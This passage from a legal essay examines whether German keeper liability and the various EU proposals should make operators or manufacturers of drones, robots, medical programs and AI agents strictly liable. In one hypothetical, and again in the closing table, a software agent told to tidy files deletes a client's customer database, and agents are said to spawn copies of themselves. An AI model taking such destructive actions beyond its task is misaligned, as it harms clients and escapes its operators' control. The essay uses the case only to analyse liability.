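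There is also less reason to apply the full severity of § 33 to cleaning robots. People can see a robot and usually step aside, whereas people on the ground can do little about a falling aircraft. A force majeure defence, like the one car keepers have, would therefore be easier to justify for robots than for aircraft.

The medical program fits much less well. Suppose a hospital's program recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a doctor follows the advice. The patient suffers a bodily injury, which § 33 covers, and producing the recommendation could count as the program's operation. But the program causes the injury only through the doctor's decision. In Zech's terms, this is the traditional path, in which a system gives information to a person, without the direct physical effect that makes robots new. The patient would have to prove that the doctor relied on the program and would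 otherwise have chosen a lower dose.

A sudden overdose might still count as an accident, but if a program misses a tumour on a scan and treatment starts eight months late, there is no sudden event. The patient would also have to prove which harm came from the delay and which from the disease, while plane crash victims seldom have to prove anything similar.

It is also hard to identify the keeper. The hospital chooses the program and uses it for its own patients, but the supplier may run it on its own computers and change it overnight. If a medical chatbot harms a patient who consults it at home, the victim is also the person who benefits from the system and decides when to use it.

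The greatest obstacle is that § 33 excludes involved people. A patient supplies the data, agrees to the treatment and has a contract with the hospital, and so resembles an aircraft passenger, whom § 33 does not protect, more than a pedestrian. If copied exactly, the aircraft rule might exclude almost everyone whom a medical program can injure. The car rule, which protects passengers, would be a better model, and German pharmaceutical law may be better still. As Zech recounts, Parliament introduced strict liability for harmful medicines after the thalidomide disaster to cover risks that science had not recognised. This liability protects the people who take the medicine.

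Suppose a bookkeeping firm instructs a software agent to tidy up old files, and the agent deletes a client's customer database. Deleting files was part of the agent's operation. The loss was sudden and can count as an accident even though the agent chose the command, just as a drone's mistaken choice of landing place can. Small errors that corrupt the records over a year would be harder to classify.

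Section 33 protects people and things, but data as such are not things under German civil law. The owner of a hard disk may argue that deletion damaged the disk by changing its physical state, but a client that stores its data on rented computers owns no disk. Even if that client could claim for the deleted data, § 33 does not cover purely financial losses such as unfulfilled orders, which may be its largest loss. A useful rule for AI agents would have to protect data expressly and specify how much of the resulting business loss it covers. Without a limit, one deleted database could lead to claims from the client's customers, their customers and so on.

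The bookkeeping firm resembles the airline that leases a jet, because it gave the agent its task and access rights. The company that supplies the underlying model resembles the bank that owns the jet less closely, because it can alter the agent's behaviour while the firm is using it. An agent may also start copies of itself or pass tasks to agents run by other companies. The register that Armbrüster considers necessary for other autonomous systems would be hard to maintain for programs that exist for only a few minutes.

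The client's claim may also fail because the client voluntarily exposed its property to the danger by giving the agent access to its database, much as the air traffic control company did by placing its equipment behind the runway. A stranger whose files happened to be on the same server would be a more deserving claimant under the copied rule. The client would have to rely on its contract with the bookkeeping firm, but it can at least negotiate backups, access rights and compensation before the agent starts work.

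## Whether the operator or the manufacturer should pay

EU lawyers took up the keeper idea in 2019 under the name "operator". The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report written for the European Commission, recommends strict liability for whoever controls the risk of a new digital technology and benefits from its operation. German law uses the same two tests to identify a keeper. The group chose "operator" as a neutral term because national laws on dangerous things variously hold the owner, the user or the keeper liable.

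The report also recognises that two parties may control the same machine. For example, a supplier's software update may change how a previously safe delivery robot behaves. The report therefore distinguishes the frontend operator, who mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, from the backend operator, who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. A private owner who decides when to use a self-driving car is the frontend operator, and the company that keeps updating the car's maps and software is the backend operator. Strict liability should fall on whichever of them has more control over the risk.

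According to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the proposal covered only technologies that operate in "non-private environments" and may cause significant harm. The group mainly had in mind things that move in public spaces, such as vehicles and drones. Cleaning and delivery robots could qualify if they were heavy or fast enough, but smart home appliances and surgical robots usually would not. Keeper liability in general is the closest German model for this proposal, because the group borrowed the tests that the aircraft and car rules share and none of the features that distinguish them.

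Three months later, the European Commission's own paper, *Bericht über die Auswirkungen künstlicher Intelligenz, des Internets der Dinge* (2020), asked whether AI applications with a specific risk need the kind of strict liability that national laws impose for operating motor vehicles, aeroplanes or nuclear power plants. Aeroplanes were only one example, and the Commission drew no lesson from aviation law in particular.

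### The Parliament's draft regulation

The draft report that rapporteur Axel Voss submitted to the European Parliament (2020) in April still called the operator the "deployer". Voss saw a gap in the law when an AI system injures strangers in a public place, because they have no contract with the deployer and can rarely prove fault. The draft compares the deployer of a high-risk system with the owner of a car or a pet, who also controls something that endangers the public in a random and unpredictable way.

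Article 4 made the deployer of a high-risk system strictly liable. Deployers could not excuse themselves by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. They could rely only on force majeure, like the keeper of a car. An annex listed the high-risk systems:

- unmanned aircraft
- vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5
- autonomous traffic management systems
- autonomous robots
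- autonomous cleaning devices for public places

The operator of the cleaning robot in the railway station would therefore have been strictly liable. The caps, €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage, match those in the German Road Traffic Act for automated cars. The drone that came down in a residential street was subject to a German limit of about €900,000 for all victims together, which these caps would have replaced. The first pedestrian's claim of €800,000 would have been well below the €10 million cap. But the draft covered only medical costs and financial losses after an injury, so any part of the €800,000 for pain and suffering would have needed another legal basis.

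For all other AI systems, Article 8 kept fault liability but presumed that the deployer was at fault. A hospital whose program recommended ten times the correct dose could have escaped liability by proving that it had chosen a suitable program, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every update. It could also have escaped liability by proving that someone had activated the program without the hospital's knowledge, despite all reasonable precautions. If a hacker had modified the system, the deployer would have had to pay whenever the hacker was untraceable or had no money. This rule is harsher than the German one for a hijacked drone, whose keeper pays only if the keeper's own carelessness made the attack possible.

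In October 2020, the European Parliament adopted a revised version, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It replaces "deployer" with "operator" and justifies the operator's liability on the ground that the operator controls a risk, "comparable to an owner of a car". The road traffic rule is thus the model for the Parliament's scheme, even though the April list began with aircraft.

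The frontend operator is the person who exercises a degree of control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation. This is close to the German definition of a keeper, but "a degree of control" is a low threshold, because Parliament counted as control any action that influences the operation and so affects third parties' exposure to its risks. A station manager who tells the cleaning firm which platforms its robot should cover might qualify.

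The April draft left backend operators to the rules for producers. The October version included them unless the Product Liability Directive, the EU law on defective products, already covered them. If there were several operators, they would be jointly liable, so the victim could demand the whole sum from any of them. The operators would then divide it among themselves according to their degree of control.

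Parliament also lowered the caps to €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage. These caps were far below the German maximum for driverless cars. The regulation was meant to override conflicting national rules on strict liability, so victims of a serious accident in Germany might have been worse off under it.

The proposed regulation defined high-risk systems as those whose autonomous operation had a significant potential to cause random harm beyond what one could reasonably expect, but strict liability would apply only to systems listed in its annex. Parliament left the annex empty, so nobody would have been strictly liable under the regulation until the Commission named the first system. The Commission was to review the list at least every six months. This approach resembles the German enumeration principle, except that an executive body could extend the list much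 faster than a national parliament passes a statute. The resolution had no legal force, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind.

### Wagner's case for the manufacturer

In September 2022, the Commission departed from the Parliament's scheme by proposing a revised Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive, both aimed mainly at manufacturers. In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, Wagner (2022) welcomed this choice "emphatically and without reservations". Wagner describes the Parliament's scheme as Germany's motor vehicle rule, modified and extended to all high-risk AI systems, and so criticizes the use of that rule as a template.

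Wagner concludes that users of fully autonomous cars should not bear the cost of accidents, because they do not control the car's speed and direction as ordinary drivers do. They are passengers, and bus passengers are not held liable when the bus has an accident. The manufacturer programmed the system and can keep improving it through updates, so if liability is meant to prevent accidents, it should fall on the manufacturer.

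Operators can still reduce accidents by using their machines less. Wagner accepts this but thinks manufacturers can produce the same effect through their prices. A manufacturer that has to pay for accidents can charge more for intensive use, as motor insurers already do.

Another objection concerns the backend operator, who according to Wagner is more or less identical to the manufacturer. Including backend operators led to a dispute about how the draft regulation would interact with the Product Liability Directive. Wagner thought the draft might exclude claims against manufacturers under the regulation wherever the directive applied. Zech thought the directive might only apply first, with the regulation filling the gaps. A victim with a claim against a software supplier would have needed a court to settle this.

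Wagner also objects to a separate regime for autonomous drones. Since § 33 already covers drones with and without a remote pilot, a new rule for autonomous ones would split the law and oblige victims to find out which kind had hit them. Suppose a pilot steers a drone until the radio link fails, and software then controls it for the last ten seconds before it hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian does not need to know this under § 33, but the defences and the cap might depend on it under a special AI regime. This is a strong objection to adding a special rule where § 33 already applies, but it does not extend to the cleaning robot, for which no strict liability exists.

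### Why the operator may still be the better first defendant

The comparison with bus passengers is less convincing, because passengers are users, not keepers. They are not liable for a bus accident, but the company that keeps the bus is, even though an employee drives. Keeper liability has never depended on who steers the vehicle. The keeper decides whether, where and how often the bus runs, and a parcel company makes the same decisions about a drone that flies itself.

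The comparison fits a private person who owns an autonomous car and only enters a destination. This owner can do little for safety beyond maintaining the car and using it less. A company with a hundred driverless vans can also compare suppliers, keep the vans away from schools in the afternoon and withdraw a model after two near misses, but German law currently treats the two keepers alike.

If the manufacturer is liable, its prices can replace only part of the operator's incentive to prevent harm. In the station robot example, daytime cleaning earned the firm €3,000 a year and caused €5,000 of expected harm. A manufacturer liable for that harm could charge the firm €5,000 a year for daytime use, and the firm would then clean only at night. But if the manufacturer spreads its costs evenly over all the robots it sells, the firm pays the same price whenever it cleans and has no reason to avoid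 the crowds. To charge by use, the manufacturer would need to know when and where each robot runs and how many people are nearby. A connected robot can report some of this, but the cleaning firm already knows it.

Victims also benefit if they can claim against the operator. The European Parliament expected the operator to be "the first visible contact point" in many cases. A commuter knocked over at the station can easily find out which firm cleans the station, but may struggle to find out who wrote the navigation software or trained the model that failed to recognise a kneeling person. An operator can insure a particular fleet in a particular place, and a statute can make this insurance compulsory, as both German keeper rules do. The Product Liability Directive does not require manufacturers to take out insurance, so a claim against a bankrupt start-up may be worthless.

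A strictly liable operator has to pay even if the machine has no defect, whereas a claim against the manufacturer fails if nobody can prove one.

Operator liability gives the victim a defendant who is easy to find, and the manufacturer still bears the cost of its defects if recourse against it works. The April draft allowed the deployer to seek recourse against the producer of a defective system, but only after paying the victim in full. German motor insurers often fail in such recourse claims. The new product liability rules may help them, because insurers that have taken over a victim's claim can also rely on those rules.

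Recourse would also supplement the contracts that Zech relies on to pass the safety incentive from operators to manufacturers. Borges's objection to Zech's accident insurance is weaker against the Parliament's scheme, because there the insurer pays on behalf of a liable operator and can raise the premium after an accident. Voss's draft firmly rejected publicly funded compensation, on the ground that it would burden taxpayers and that the insurance market could develop suitable products.

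Under Wagner's proposal, operators would remain liable for fault, and those who keep cars or aircraft would also remain strictly liable. The disagreement therefore concerns other machines. If the manufacturer is made liable for these instead of the operator, the victim has no strictly liable defendant unless the product is defective.

### The withdrawn directive and the new calls for strict liability

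The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive (*Richtlinie über KI-Haftung*, 2022) contained a few rules of evidence for fault-based claims. It left the basis of liability and the amount of compensation to national law, and would not have created operator liability.

Its most important rule was a presumption of causation. According to the European Commission, the victim first had to prove that someone had breached a duty relevant to the damage, and that a causal link with the AI system's performance was reasonably likely. The court could then presume that the breach had caused the damage, unless the defendant proved otherwise, for instance by showing a different cause. The Commission's example of a breach was an operator of parcel drones who ignores the instructions for use. Victims would also have had easier access to evidence.

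The first pedestrian in the drone example could have used these rules to claim the €200,000 above the cap, but only after proving that the company had breached a duty. If the company had done everything correctly, the directive would not have helped the pedestrian.

Wagner doubted that the second directive was needed. It borrowed its definitions from the AI Act, which imposes most of its duties on providers, and providers are largely the same companies as the manufacturers already covered by product liability. In September 2024, however, the Parliament's research service recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and adding strict liability, as reported in Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

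*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament from July, revived the idea of strict operator liability by calling for a single operator to be strictly liable for high-risk AI systems. The study finds both the revised Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn proposal insufficient for these systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. Bertolini considers the original proposal worse than no legislation, as MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports, and suggests turning it into a strict liability rule.

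An earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini 2020), proposed a rule that differs from both the aircraft rule and the car rule. The party best able to control and manage a risk would be strictly liable, as the single entry point for claims, regardless of who benefits. That party might be the manufacturer in one industry and the user in another. A single defendant is simpler for victims than the Parliament's group of jointly liable operators, provided the law names that defendant in advance. Otherwise, victims would have to find out who could best manage the risk, which is the kind of technical inquiry that strict liability is supposed to spare them.

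Another drawback of using the AI Act's high-risk category for liability is that it includes some systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems can seriously harm people without physically injuring them or damaging their property. The legislature would have to decide whether to compensate discrimination and lost income without fault, which neither German keeper rule does.

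### What the new product liability rules cover

The other 2022 proposal, the new Product Liability Directive, became law, and in October 2026 the Bundestag passed the German act implementing it. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the act applies from 9 December 2026 and calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989.

Software now counts as a product however the supplier delivers it, so the new rules cover apps, cloud services and AI systems. They also take account of the manufacturer's continuing influence through updates and connected services, so a drone maker's responsibility may continue after the drone leaves the factory. These changes strengthen Wagner's objection to a separate liability for backend operators, because much of what they do now falls under product liability.

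A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the directive requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. A cleaning robot driving straight into a person kneeling in plain view is probably such a malfunction. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption in both cases. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, victims can also claim against importers and, in some circumstances, online platforms.

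The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) limits the new rules to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A drone first sold in November 2026 and never substantially modified will remain under the old act, even if it crashes in 2030. The old and new rules will therefore coexist for years, and victims will have to find out when the product was first sold.

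### Harms for which nobody is strictly liable

The following table applies the existing keeper rules and the new product liability rules to some of the earlier examples and a few related cases:

| Harm | Keeper or operator liable without fault | Manufacturer liable without fault |
|---|---|---|
| Self-flying drone injures a pedestrian | Yes, up to the caps | Only for a defect |
| Driverless van injures a pedestrian | Yes, up to the caps | Only for a defect |
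| Cleaning robot injures a commuter | No | Only for a defect |
| Medical program leads a doctor to give an overdose | No | Only for a defect |
| Software agent deletes private family photos | No | Only for a defect |
| Cleaning robot destroys a shop's stock | No | No |
| Software agent deletes a firm's customer database | No | No |
| Hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant | No | No |

The shop has no claim in the last column because product liability does not protect property that people use exclusively for their business. For the same reason, an electricity company whose line a drone has damaged cannot claim against the manufacturer under the product liability act, though it can claim under § 33. The new protection for data likewise excludes data used for professional purposes. The rejected applicant has suffered no injury or damage to property or data, so they would have to rely on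 other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

Where the table requires a defect, the victim's claim depends on how much safety people are entitled to expect. If a program misses a faint tumour that most radiologists would also have missed, a court may find that the program was as safe as people were entitled to expect, even though the patient's treatment started eight months late. The manufacturer may also have a defence if the defect could not have been discovered given the state of scientific knowledge. This defence is most likely to help manufacturers of new technologies, for which Zech sees the strongest case for strict liability.

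Free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity is also exempt. If a hospital installs such a program itself and the program gives a dangerous recommendation, the patient will probably have no one to hold strictly liable. A company that builds the same program into a medical device and sells the device is liable for the defect.
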